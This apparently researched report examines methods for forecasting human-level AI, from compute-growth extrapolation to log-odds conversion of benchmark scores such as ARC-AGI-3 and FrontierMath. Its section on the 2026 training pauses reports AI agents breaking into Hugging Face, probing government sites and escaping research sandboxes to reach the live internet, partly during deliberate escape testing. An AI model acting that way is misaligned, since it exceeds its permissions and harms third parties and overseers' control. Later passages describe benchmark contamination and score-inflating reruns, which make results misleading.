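| Condition | Human Genome Project | Research towards human-level AI |
|---|---|---|
| Known total | About 3 billion bases, known from the start | No agreed endpoint |
| Identical units | Most bases cost about the same to read | Tasks vary greatly in difficulty |
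| Work that can be split up | 20 centres in six countries worked on separate pieces | Partly: teams can run experiments side by side, but results decide what to try next |
| Measured, falling cost | Price per base | Price of computing, but no price for a step towards human level |
| Method proven on a smaller case | Yeast and a bacterium already sequenced | AI matches people at some tasks, but researchers dispute whether the same methods will extend to all |

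Not knowing the total may matter less than it seems, because a goal ten times as far away adds only 3.3 doublings if the doubling continues. Whether it continues depends mostly on the second condition. Sequencing the two-billionth base was much like sequencing the first, so each improvement in the machines made all the remaining ordinary bases cheaper to sequence. The repetitive regions were a different kind of problem, and the forecast failed there even though the total was known and prices were still falling. If the remaining problems in AI resemble those already solved, more computing power and money should keep reducing them. If some are more like the repetitive regions, a steady trend on the rest is little help in predicting when researchers will solve them. Kurzweil and Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen later disagreed about which case describes research on intelligence.

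METR's time horizon is the closest thing AI has to a measure that can be used the way Kurzweil used the count of bases. If models could handle 20-hour tasks and the goal were 2,000-hour tasks, about a working year, progress would be 1% complete, with 6.6 doublings left. But the forecaster would still have to defend that goal and show that the later doublings would be no harder than the earlier ones.

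### Choosing examples that succeeded

The genome project is a famous example because it succeeded, and both of Kurzweil's accounts date from after it ended. One success picked afterwards can show that a project only 1% done halfway through its schedule can still finish, but not how likely that is. Plenty of projects must have stalled at 1%, but few people tell stories about them. To estimate the likelihood, one would have to list projects that were 1% done at the halfway point, before anyone knew the outcome, and then count how many finished.

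Kurzweil's 2007 talk also includes a failure, Pfizer's heart drug torcetrapib. He describes it as very effective in mid-stage trials, with a record $1 billion to be spent on the final ones. According to a footnote in the published version, those trials ended in 2006 because too many patients taking the drug had died. Kurzweil does say that individual technologies are unpredictable and that only their overall effect can be forecast. Predicting when one particular goal, such as human-level AI, will be reached requires the kind of forecast he says is unreliable.

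Evidence of the genome project's rapid growth was available in advance, so the example doesn't rely only on hindsight. Sequencers took about twenty years to finish their first 40 million human bases and six months to finish the next 40 million. JASON published that comparison when 97.3% of the work remained. In 2014, Aaron Dollar estimated that robotic grasping was under 1% done and speeding up, but he gave no such measurement. His estimate would fit a field in the genome project's position in early 1997 just as well as one that stays near 1% for decades.

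## Checking which inputs produced the past progress

JASON could tell that the genome project was on course at 2.7% because it knew about the machines, prices and budgets that the output depended on. Hanson's calculation leaves out the equivalent facts about AI. The inputs to AI research, chiefly researchers' time, computing power, data and money, grew enormously over the twenty years his respondents looked back on. Drawing on interviews with the AI forecaster Carl Shulman, Mark Xu argues that accounting for this growth rules out a forecast of several centuries.

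### Xu and Shulman's argument

The argument begins with an example about savings. At 10% growth a year, $1 takes about 217 years to become $1 billion and only 24 more to become $10 billion. If the target is $10 billion, a saver with $1 billion has a tenth of it, so the percent-complete formula would give about 1,950 more years. On a logarithmic scale, the same saver has completed nine of the ten tenfold increases, and the formula correctly gives 24 years.

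Xu and Shulman then consider Hanson's median answer, which implies 372 more years at the average rate of progress over the previous twenty. The computing power available to AI researchers grew by a factor of perhaps a thousand in those twenty years. Anyone who expects progress to continue at the old rate because conditions will stay the same is also assuming that computing power will keep growing as it did.

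They extrapolate two trends. World output grows by 3.5% a year, so if developers spend a constant share of it on the largest training run, that budget rises about 10⁵-fold in 372 years. The price of a computation falls tenfold every 7.7 years, so each dollar eventually buys about 10⁴⁸ times as much computation. Multiplying the two gives 10⁵³ times as much computing power for a single training run. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, took roughly 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic, so the largest run at the end of the 372 years would take about 10⁷⁶ FLOP.

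Xu and Shulman intend to show that 10⁷⁶ FLOP exceeds physical limits. According to Landauer's principle, every irreversible step of computation requires a minimum amount of energy. At room temperature, all the sunlight that has ever reached Earth could power about 10⁵⁵ such steps. Evolution produced human intelligence with no more energy than that, so intelligence can't require 10⁷⁶ FLOP.

They also left out the rising share of the economy that goes to AI. The computing power used for the largest models had grown tenfold a year for several years before they wrote, and including that growth would make the result even more extreme.

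The respondents may still have been right that their fields had come 5% or 10% of the way. Xu and Shulman conclude that such percentages don't rise evenly as inputs grow, and that most of what people perceive as progress must come during the last few tenfold increases. They support this by comparing humans with chimpanzees. A human brain has less than ten times as much tissue as a chimpanzee's, and chimpanzees appeared after more than 99% of evolution's timespan, yet few people would say that an AI with a chimpanzee's abilities was 90% of the way to human level. The comparison is loose, because people owe much of their ability to language and accumulated culture as well as to larger brains. But it shows how a small increase in one input can accompany a large change in perceived progress.

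### How far the argument reaches

The argument is strongest against the longest forecasts. Veterans in the 2016 survey implied a wait of 142 years, by which time the same two trends would bring the largest training run to about 10⁴³ FLOP. Xu and Shulman consider that figure more arguable but still extremely high, since it is about the scale of evolution's computation and human designers should be able to do much better than evolution.

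Over 36 years, the median forecast in the whole 2016 survey, the two trends would bring the largest training runs to only about 10²⁸ FLOP, and developers may already be close to that. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has guessed that Anthropic trained Claude Mythos, a model it announced in 2026, with around 10²⁷ FLOP. If he is right, the largest runs grew 10,000-fold in about six years. At the rate of the two trends, that growth in computing power would have taken 28 years, more than three quarters of the 36-year forecast.

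All of this assumes that computing power is what limits progress. An opponent can reply that researchers mainly lack ideas, and that even with unlimited computing power they wouldn't know how to build human-level AI. If so, the thousandfold growth in computing power had little to do with the progress Hanson's respondents saw, and we can't learn what human-level AI requires by extrapolating that growth for 372 years.

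That reply supports a long forecast only if good ideas arrive at a steady yearly rate, regardless of how many people look for them or how many experiments they run. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes this as unlikely because researchers need computing power to find out which of their ideas work. A shortage of ideas can therefore come partly from a shortage of experiments. Progress in language since 2016 also fits Xu and Shulman's account, because it sped up while training runs grew enormously. But researchers also changed their methods over those years, so we can't tell from the record how much improvement computing power alone would have brought.

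It would be hard for Hanson to make the opponent's reply, because he has suggested that progress follows inputs. He once proposed that there may always be plenty of decent ideas for better algorithms, most of which researchers can't explore until hardware improves. Elsewhere he discusses an economy that doubles every month and is run by "ems", software copies of human brains. He equates three centuries of AI progress at past rates with twenty doublings of today's world economy, and says that if ten of those doublings remained, the ems would complete them in ten months.

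Hanson's forecast therefore depends on which input one counts and how fast it grows. In twenty years the economy doubles a little more than once, while computing power for AI doubled about ten times. Three centuries at past rates would mean twenty doublings of the economy but 150 doublings of computing power, or a 10⁴⁵-fold increase. Only the first seems possible, so a forecaster who thinks computing power drives progress can't treat Hanson's percentages as equal steps.

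### Returns to research and the shape of progress

Growing inputs can produce any of several curves, depending on the returns to research, meaning how much further progress a given increase in inputs yields. Let X be the total input so far and P the progress made. With logarithmic returns, every tenfold increase in X adds the same amount, a:

P = a log₁₀ X

If X grows tenfold every two years, P rises by a every two years, which is linear progress. With constant-elasticity returns, a 1% increase in X always raises P by the same percentage, ε (the elasticity):

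P = bX^ε

where b is a constant. If X doubles every d years, P doubles every d/ε years, which is exponential progress. A field with a flat budget adds the same amount to X each year, so X takes longer and longer to grow tenfold. With logarithmic returns, such a field would gain as much in its first ten years, after year 1, as in the ninety years that follow.

| Returns to research | Inputs | Progress over time |
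|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | Growing exponentially | Linear |
| Constant elasticity | Growing exponentially | Exponential |
| Logarithmic | Same amount every year | Slowing |
| Constant elasticity of 0.5 | Same amount every year | Slowing, with the square root of time |

The top two rows can describe the same progress on different scales, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index and the time horizon.

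A change in how fast inputs grow matters on either scale. Suppose returns are logarithmic and inputs go from growing tenfold every two years to doubling every two years. On a log scale, a doubling is 0.301 of a tenfold increase (log₁₀ 2), so progress falls to 30% of its former pace and the remaining time rises about 3.3-fold, for example from two and a half years to more than eight.

The factor of 3.3 is the same for constant-elasticity returns. In both cases the goal requires some fixed multiple of today's inputs, M, and the remaining time depends only on how quickly inputs grow by that multiple:

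remaining time = log₁₀ M / g

where g is the number of tenfold increases per year. If the goal takes 10,000 times today's inputs, four tenfold increases remain. They take 8 years at the faster rate and about 27 at the slower one. This formula doesn't need a percentage complete. It does need an estimate of M, which is just as hard to get, but evidence about brains and evolution can at least rule out some values.

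### How fast inputs are growing

Computing power is the best-documented input. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used OpenAI's tax filings and Epoch AI's data to reconstruct the company's research computing from 2018 to 2025. They counted training runs and experiments, but not the computing that serves customers, and found that the total grew exponentially. A later post, *METR Time Horizons*, summarises their finding as growth of three to four times a year, about the same rate as time horizons.

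Much of this growth must have come from spending. If computing power grows 3.5-fold a year and each dollar buys 1.35 times as much as it did the year before (the price trend Xu and Shulman used), spending has to grow about 2.6-fold a year.

| Input | Growth per year | Doubling time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research computing at OpenAI | 3–4 times | 6–8 months | Whitfill and colleagues |
| Computing per dollar | 1.35 times | 28 months | Xu and Shulman's price trend |
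| Spending on research computing | About 2.6 times | 9 months | Calculated from the two rows above |
| Staff at OpenAI | 1.6 times | 18 months | Epoch AI |

Research also makes algorithms more efficient, so the same chips achieve more. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that this had the same effect as a further 3.5-fold increase in computing power each year. Their 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 37, so the estimate is very uncertain.

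The size of the largest training run is a poor measure of total research computing. In one forecast, Whitfill and colleagues assume that training uses only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing and experiments use the rest. This distinction matters for explaining Anthropic's recent acceleration. METR found that the company's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training computing was not the reason, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research.

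Tadepalli objects that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more computing power for experiments. In his formula, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45, so doubling the computing power for experiments raises progress by 37% with labour unchanged. Once he allows for growth in computing power, AI's share of the acceleration falls from 80% to under half. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, likewise credits the company's acceleration in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and less to automation, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026).

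Outsiders can't determine which inputs produced the past progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A forecaster should at least ask how much all research computing grew, and be wary of an explanation that mentions only the largest training run.

A single jump can also reflect a one-off increase in inputs. Todd suggests in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos's results may have come from an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic can't keep repeating.

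### Why growth in computing power may slow

A developer that spent $10 billion a year and increased its spending 2.6-fold annually would be spending over $1 trillion after five years. Anthropic raised about $81 billion when it went public in November 2026, so investors are still willing to pay for growth, but no company can outgrow the economy for long. If spending stopped rising, computing power would grow only as fast as chips get cheaper, which is 1.35 times a year. At that rate, the 10,000-fold increase in the earlier example would take 31 years, compared with about seven at 3.5 times a year.

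The time it takes to build data centres also limits how fast computing power can grow. Larger data centres need more chips and electricity, which companies have to order well in advance. These lead times are getting longer, and Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI expect them to slow the growth of computing power even if money remains available.

Whitfill and colleagues calculate what a slowdown would do to METR's time horizon. In their model, the time horizon depends on training computing multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms, and researchers improve algorithms by running experiments. More computing power therefore helps twice, once in training and once in research:

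growth of time horizon = ε(1 + r) × growth of computing power

Here ε is the elasticity of the time horizon with respect to the computing power used for training when algorithms stay the same, and r is the growth in algorithmic efficiency for each unit of growth in experiments. With their rough figures of 0.45 for ε and 0.95 for r, the multiplier is about 0.9. That fits the historical data, in which OpenAI's computing power and time horizons grew at nearly the same rate.

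Because the multiplier is constant, halving the growth of computing power halves the growth of the time horizon. If the number of research staff also matters and keeps growing as before, the growth of the time horizon falls by about 45% instead of 50%.

To test the constant ε, the researchers compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Models in each family use the same algorithms, so differences between them mostly reflect computing power. On logarithmic scales, the time horizon rose in a roughly straight line as computing power increased about 10,000-fold, though the line bent slightly at the top. One shared slope explained 91% of the remaining variation, or 95% after correcting for some models' inefficient use of computing power. The researchers do not consider evidence from two families decisive.

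OpenAI's spending projections imply that its computing power will grow at close to the historical rate until about 2028, then more slowly. On that path, models reach a one-month time horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, the delay is seven years rather than four, because more of the progress toward this harder goal must come after growth slows.

If returns diminish, as the bend in the line may indicate, a slowdown would delay the one-week time horizon by seven years instead of two. That range is a good reason to report several dates for any forecast that runs past 2028.

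The starting point of this forecast already looks out of date, because it assumes that time horizons double every seven months, while *METR Time Horizons* describes a doubling time of about 3.5 months in 2024–2025. Two years at that pace makes time horizons roughly ten times as long as the old trend would have, and computing costs grew no faster than before. The post attributes the faster pace to reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, and infers that progress depends less on computing power than people had believed.

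This is evidence against the strict version of the model, in which growth in time horizons can't speed up unless growth in computing power does. It is weaker evidence against a future slowdown, because developers got large gains from RL while it used only a small fraction of their training compute. As that fraction rises, further growth in RL will require growth in total training compute. Whitfill and colleagues state that the model also leaves out any acceleration from AI doing the research itself.

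Computing power might not be what limits progress. METR's researchers list data, the computing needed to run models, and experiments as other possible bottlenecks, but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

### The training pauses of 2026

Companies also cut their own inputs in 2026 by deliberately pausing some of their training. After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI halted RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer. It paused training again in September, when a research model got limited access to the internet. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* counts this as OpenAI's second pause in three months. In November, Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its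 basic abilities.

| Company | What it stopped | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | RL training on its latest models for release, for two weeks | Over |
| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models, for 11 days | Over. RL training resumed on 1 October |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | Still in force. Pretraining is due to start in January |

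OpenAI ended its September pause after tightening security and blocking internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). To find weak points, it had directed teams of AI agents to try to break out of its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that some of the agents reached the live internet.

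None of these pauses stopped all research. OpenAI says that some work resumed during the summer pause, and Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research during its delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). If most research computing goes to experiments, as at OpenAI, postponing one large run leaves most of that computing available. Data centres also keep growing during a pause, so the postponed run may be larger when it starts.

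A pause like this changes a forecast much less than a lasting slowdown does. If inputs stopped growing for six weeks and then resumed growing at the old pace, every later milestone would arrive six weeks late. The slowdown in Whitfill and colleagues' main forecast delays a one-month time horizon by four years.

Anthropic's other changes could last longer. UA.News reports that the company has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, and that more than 100 other employees are following. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research later ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Both changes reduce the labour available for building more capable models, but neither Anthropic nor its critics have published an estimate of how much.

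How much the pretraining delay sets Anthropic back is uncertain. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. One commenter asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway, which nobody outside the company can check.

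Limits on every developer would matter more. Amodei wants the law to block companies from training models past certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, and Pachocki has proposed that companies agree on a common ceiling until they can monitor their models better. Neither proposal is in force. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the delay will continue beyond January if the company isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by then.

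## Converting a benchmark score into time remaining

Forecasting from inputs requires a estimate of how much more computing power or labour the goal needs, and nobody has a reliable one. Forecasters can instead start from benchmark scores, which are already percentages and measure what models can do. But a score of 30% means only that a model earned 30% of the points on one set of questions. The same model would score higher on an easier set, so the score isn't the fraction of progress completed toward any goal beyond that set.

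The ARC-AGI tests show how much a score depends on the choice of questions. The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the first, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. ARC Prize, a non-profit that Chollet co-founded, released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. Its puzzles take people about 300 seconds each, compared with 30 for the first test, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's paper on the newest test. That test was released in March 2026 and consists of games without instructions. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the Anthropic model scored 97.5% on the first test, 88.3% on the second and 30.2% on the third, all at the same setting.

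Low scores on a new version are partly by design. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version as "easy for humans, hard for AI", so the designers look for tasks that current models fail.

A score of 100% can also be well above average human performance. ARC Prize accepted a game for ARC-AGI-3 if at least two of the ten or so people who tried it finished it. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* shows that only 2 of 12 people finished one of the public games. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. For ARC-AGI-2, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* puts the human baseline at around 50%. These figures are the right targets for forecasting when models will match a typical person on these tests.

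### Why scores follow an S-curve

METR estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve to its successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, write the relation as

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task, h is its time horizon, t is the time the task takes a skilled human, and β sets how sharply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When h equals t, the term in brackets is zero and p is 50%.

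The relation is simpler in odds. The odds of success are p/(1 − p), so a 20% chance means odds of 1 to 4. Taking the logarithm gives the log-odds, which are zero at 50%, negative below it and positive above it:

log(p/(1 − p)) = β(log h − log t)

Now suppose the time horizon starts at h₀ and doubles every d months. After s months, log h = log h₀ + (s/d) log 2, and substituting this gives

log(p/(1 − p)) = β log(h₀/t) + (β log 2/d) × s

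When all the tasks are the same length, s is the only variable on the right side of the equation, so the log-odds rise in a straight line. Converting the log-odds back into a percentage gives the logistic curve from the start of this report. The curve has a ceiling of 100% and reaches its midpoint in the month when the time horizon equals the length of the tasks.

The derivation assumes that time horizons grow exponentially, which Ge and colleagues dispute. It also assumes that β is the same for every model. METR originally estimated a separate β for each model, but Nguyen and Fithian found that a version with a single shared β better predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting, by 11 of 12 measures.

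Suppose β is 1 and the time horizon doubles every four months. The odds of success are then h/t. The third column of the table shows the score on a benchmark where every task takes 16 hours.

| Month | Time horizon | Score if all tasks take 16 hours | Score if half take 1 hour and half take 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 minutes | 1.5% | 10% |
| 8 | 1 hour | 5.9% | 25% |
| 16 | 4 hours | 20% | 41% |
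| 24 | 16 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 32 | 64 hours | 80% | 59% |
| 40 | 256 hours | 94% | 75% |

In month 8, a straight line through the first two scores on the 16-hour tasks would put a score of 50% almost seven years away, but the score reaches 50% just 16 months later. Near the top, a straight line overestimates progress instead. The score gains 30 points between months 24 and 32 but only 14 in the next eight months, although the time horizon quadruples in both periods. A score that levels off near 100% is therefore no evidence that the models are improving more slowly.

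### What a spread of difficulty does

Most benchmarks mix easy and hard questions. Each level of difficulty has an S-curve with a different midpoint, and the overall score is the average of these curves. The last column of the table shows an extreme mixture. The score takes 16 months to rise from 20% to 80% when every task is 16 hours long, but about 37 months on the mixed set. The mixed score rises slowly in the middle because models have nearly mastered the short tasks and can't yet do many of the long ones. Someone who didn't know the mix of tasks could easily mistake this for a slowdown in AI.

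If a benchmark's tasks are spread evenly across a wide range of difficulty, the middle of the curve is nearly straight, so a straight-line forecast works reasonably well until the score nears 100%. The best curve to fit therefore depends partly on the mix of tasks.

Tasks that take people the same amount of time can also vary in difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian allow for this by giving each of METR's tasks its own difficulty and averaging over the spread of difficulties. They also plotted models' chance of success, on a log-odds scale, against release date for fixed task lengths from 15 seconds to 16 hours. The curves for 4-minute and 15-minute tasks run close together, which fits the flat stretch they found between 2 and 30 minutes.

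### Putting models and questions on one scale

Item response theory is a set of statistical methods for jointly estimating test takers' ability and the difficulty of the questions. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, the log-odds of a correct answer equal ability minus difficulty. METR's relation has the same form, with the logarithm of the time horizon as ability and the logarithm of the task's length as difficulty.

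Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses a version with one more number per question to combine several mathematics benchmarks:

p = σ(a(θ − b))

θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. Software searches for the values that best reproduce the record of which models answered which questions.

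Two tests can be put on a common scale if some of the same models have taken both. Suppose an older model scores 88% on an easy test and 12% on a hard one. In log-odds, these are about +2 and −2, so if a is 1 for both tests, the hard test is 4 units more difficult. A newer model scores 50% on the hard test, which makes it 2 units more able than the older one. We can then estimate, without running the easy test, that the newer model's expected log-odds on it are 4, or a score of 98%.

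To get a date, the forecaster chooses a target score and calculates the ability it requires. Writing L for the log-odds of the target score and g for the yearly growth in ability,

remaining time = (b + L/a − θ)/g

If the newer model is the current best and ability has been growing by 2 units a year, models should reach 88% on the hard test in about a year. This estimate applies only to a particular set of questions and doesn't predict when AI will reach human level. Epoch AI fixed the units of its mathematics scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

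The Epoch Capabilities Index also relies on item response theory. Nguyen and Fithian explain that the index doesn't tie ability to an outside measure such as human working time, which lets it combine many benchmarks but makes the result harder to interpret. The two approaches can agree closely. When Nguyen and Fithian calculated the models' abilities from METR's data and rescaled them, the results were almost identical to METR's time horizons on a logarithmic scale.

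One ability score per model is still a simplification. In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 and no more than 3% on ARC-AGI-2, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. In log-odds, the second test was at least 3.6 units harder for o3 but only 1.6 units harder for Claude Opus 5. The Rasch model requires the gap to be the same for both. A few faulty questions could hold down scores near 100%, and the mix of difficulty within each test also matters. Epoch AI's mathematics index avoids some of these problems by rating each question separately.

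### ARC-AGI-3 in 2026

In ARC-AGI-3, the player sees a grid of coloured cells and must discover the controls, the rules and the goal by trying things. The score measures efficiency. For each completed level, ARC Prize divides the number of actions a typical successful human needed by the number the model used, then squares the result. A model that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25% for the level. Later levels count for more, so completing the first three levels of a five-level game at human efficiency earns 40%.

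The relation derived above applies to the share of tasks passed, whereas ARC-AGI-3 scores are based on squared efficiency. The difference may be small in practice, because leading models tend either to misunderstand a game or to play it about as efficiently as people do, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The table shows four scores on the test's semi-private games, which ARC Prize doesn't publish. All come from its standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. The June score comes from ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

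| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | −5.29 |
| 1 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | −4.18 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | −0.84 |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 0.52 |

A forecaster on 24 July who used only the March and July scores, which are 121 days apart, would see a rise of 29.66 points, or 0.245 a day. Another 41 days at that rate would add 10 points, so a straight line predicts 40% for 3 September. On the log-odds scale, the rise is 4.45 units, or 0.0368 a day. Another 41 days would add 1.51 and bring the log-odds to 0.67, which is 66%. The actual score was 62.7%, so the log-odds forecast was about 3 points too high and the straight-line forecast was 22 points too low.

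The two methods also give very different dates for reaching 95%. The log-odds line gets there in early November 2026 and the straight line in mid-April 2027. The log-odds line can't forecast a perfect score, because the log-odds of 100% are infinite. The forecaster has to choose a lower target, and the choice matters when a use of AI requires very high reliability.

This is one case, chosen after the result was known, so it proves little. Other pairs of scores from the same table give much worse forecasts for September.

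| Scores used | Straight line | Log-odds line |
|---|---|---|
| March and June | 3% | 7% |
| March and July | 40% | 66% |
| June and July | 52% | 85% |

On 1 June, both methods would have missed almost all of the coming rise. On 24 July, a forecaster using the two most recent scores in the table would have done better with the straight line than with the log-odds line. The log-odds line looks good in the middle row partly because it averages slow progress in spring with very fast progress in early summer.

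Scores near zero are especially unreliable on this scale. The semi-private set has 55 games, so each game is worth 1.8 points and the March score equals about a quarter of one game. The log-odds forecast for September would have been 71% if the March score had been 0.25%, and 61% if it had been 1%, while the straight-line forecast would barely have changed. ARC Prize also revised the scoring in April, which raised scores by about half a point. The 0.50% comes from a version of the paper dated after that change, but a technical decision like that can easily double a score that small.

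The models also ran under different conditions. ARC Prize had time to test Opus 5 only at its "high" reasoning setting, while Astra's 62.7% came from its "max" setting. At "high", Astra scored 54.8%, about halfway between the two forecasts, although "high" may not mean the same amount of reasoning at both companies. ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so some of the difference could be chance.

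To compare the two methods fairly, someone would have to use many benchmarks, decide in advance which scores to use, and compare the errors. Until someone does that, the derivation is the best argument for the log-odds line, and one successful forecast adds little to it.

### FrontierMath Tier 4

Tier 4 is the hardest level of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. The record later reached 48%, and in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI rounds this to 98% and calls the test saturated, meaning that too few unsolved problems remain to distinguish better models.

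In log-odds, the scores are −2.9, −0.1 and 3.7. The second step looks larger than the first (3.8 units compared with 2.9), but the problems changed between the second and third scores. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. A model that solves a problem correctly can get no credit if the answer key is wrong, so the highest possible score on the old test may have been well below 100%.

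Suppose, as an extreme case, that errors had made 21 of the 50 original Tier 4 problems (42%) impossible to get right. The model that scored 48% would then have solved 24 of the 29 sound problems, or 83%, and the first model would have solved about 9% of them. The first step would become 3.9 units and the second 2.1, so the first step would look larger instead of the second. The true effect is probably smaller, because many errors don't make a correct answer count as wrong and Tier 4 may have had a different error rate. Someone would have to run the older models on the corrected problems to find out.

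### A long flat start

The same curve explains why a benchmark score can stay near zero for years while models improve. With β at 1, a model whose time horizon is 1/4,096 of the length of the tasks has about a 0.02% chance of solving each one. After six doublings, a 64-fold improvement, the chance is 1.5%. On a test with 120 tasks, the expected number solved rises only from about zero to about two.

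ARC-AGI-2 had a start like this. In April 2025, o3 solved at most 3% of it, and a forecaster who relied on the score could have concluded that models were barely making progress. The winner of that year's competition, which limited entrants' computing power, reached 24.03%, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* gives 52.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. By July 2026, 15 months after o3's result, Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4% at its highest setting.

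But while a benchmark score is zero, a forecaster can't tell whether it is about to rise. The log-odds of zero are undefined, and a test that no model passes can't show how far short the models fall. Designers can partly fix this by including easier versions of the same tasks or giving credit for partial solutions. ARC-AGI-1 also shows that a rise may depend on a change of method. *ARC-AGI-3* attributes the breakthrough to models that reason at length before answering, and reports that models without this ability still do poorly on ARC-AGI-1's 2019 puzzles. A curve fitted to the earlier models could not have predicted when that change would come.

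### Reasons to distrust a rapid rise

Developers work hardest on what they can measure. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of its four measures, but all three concentrate on programming and mathematics. Companies target those areas, which suit reinforcement learning because software can check the answers automatically. The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML is a set of unusual machine learning tasks that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI notes that it might have missed a change because it had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models.

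Some of the improvement can also come from training on very similar questions. A developer can have a model invent puzzles in the style of a benchmark, solve them, check the solutions, and train on the correct ones, millions of times. The model then needs much less ability to handle anything new in order to score well. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that something like this has happened with the first two ARC tests, intentionally or not. In one case, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the tests' code for colours, in which 3 is green and 6 is magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the name of the test.

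Keeping the questions secret helps, but companies run their models on their own servers, so ARC Prize has to send them the semi-private games. It requires the companies not to keep the data but acknowledges that some may leak over time, which is one reason it plans to release a new version of the benchmark roughly every year.

Changes in the test setup can affect a score as much as changes in the model. In the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes in its replies. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol could also keep its private reasoning between moves and summarise old material instead of losing it. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with no change to the model.

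ARC Prize found an even larger effect with Astra. In its Provider Adapter harness, which uses features of this kind, Astra scored 98.6% at the "max" setting, compared with 62.7% in the standard harness. On the March–July line, that difference equals more than three months of progress. Astra's best score in the adapter was 99.9%, and it scored 96.7% even with reasoning switched off.

Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored in the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the site's own launch coverage did the same. The proper comparison is between 62.7% and 7.8%, and the rise is still very large. Even scores from the standard harness may not be comparable across companies. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize tested OpenAI's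 models through an older interface that lacked features available to Claude. If so, the rise from July to September would be larger than the scores indicate.

ARC Prize's standard harness is better for comparing models over time, while the adapter comes closer to how people use the products. A forecaster can use either, as long as every score on the line comes from the same harness. Custom setups can make the forecast meaningless. TNW reports that software built by Nvidia let Opus 5, which had scored 30.2%, complete every level.

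Published scores can also change. After OpenAI posted Astra's results, the FrontierMath score it listed for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy use the term "benchmaxxing" for rerunning a test under different conditions until the score improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI replied that scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch, and suggested that companies explain any later revision.

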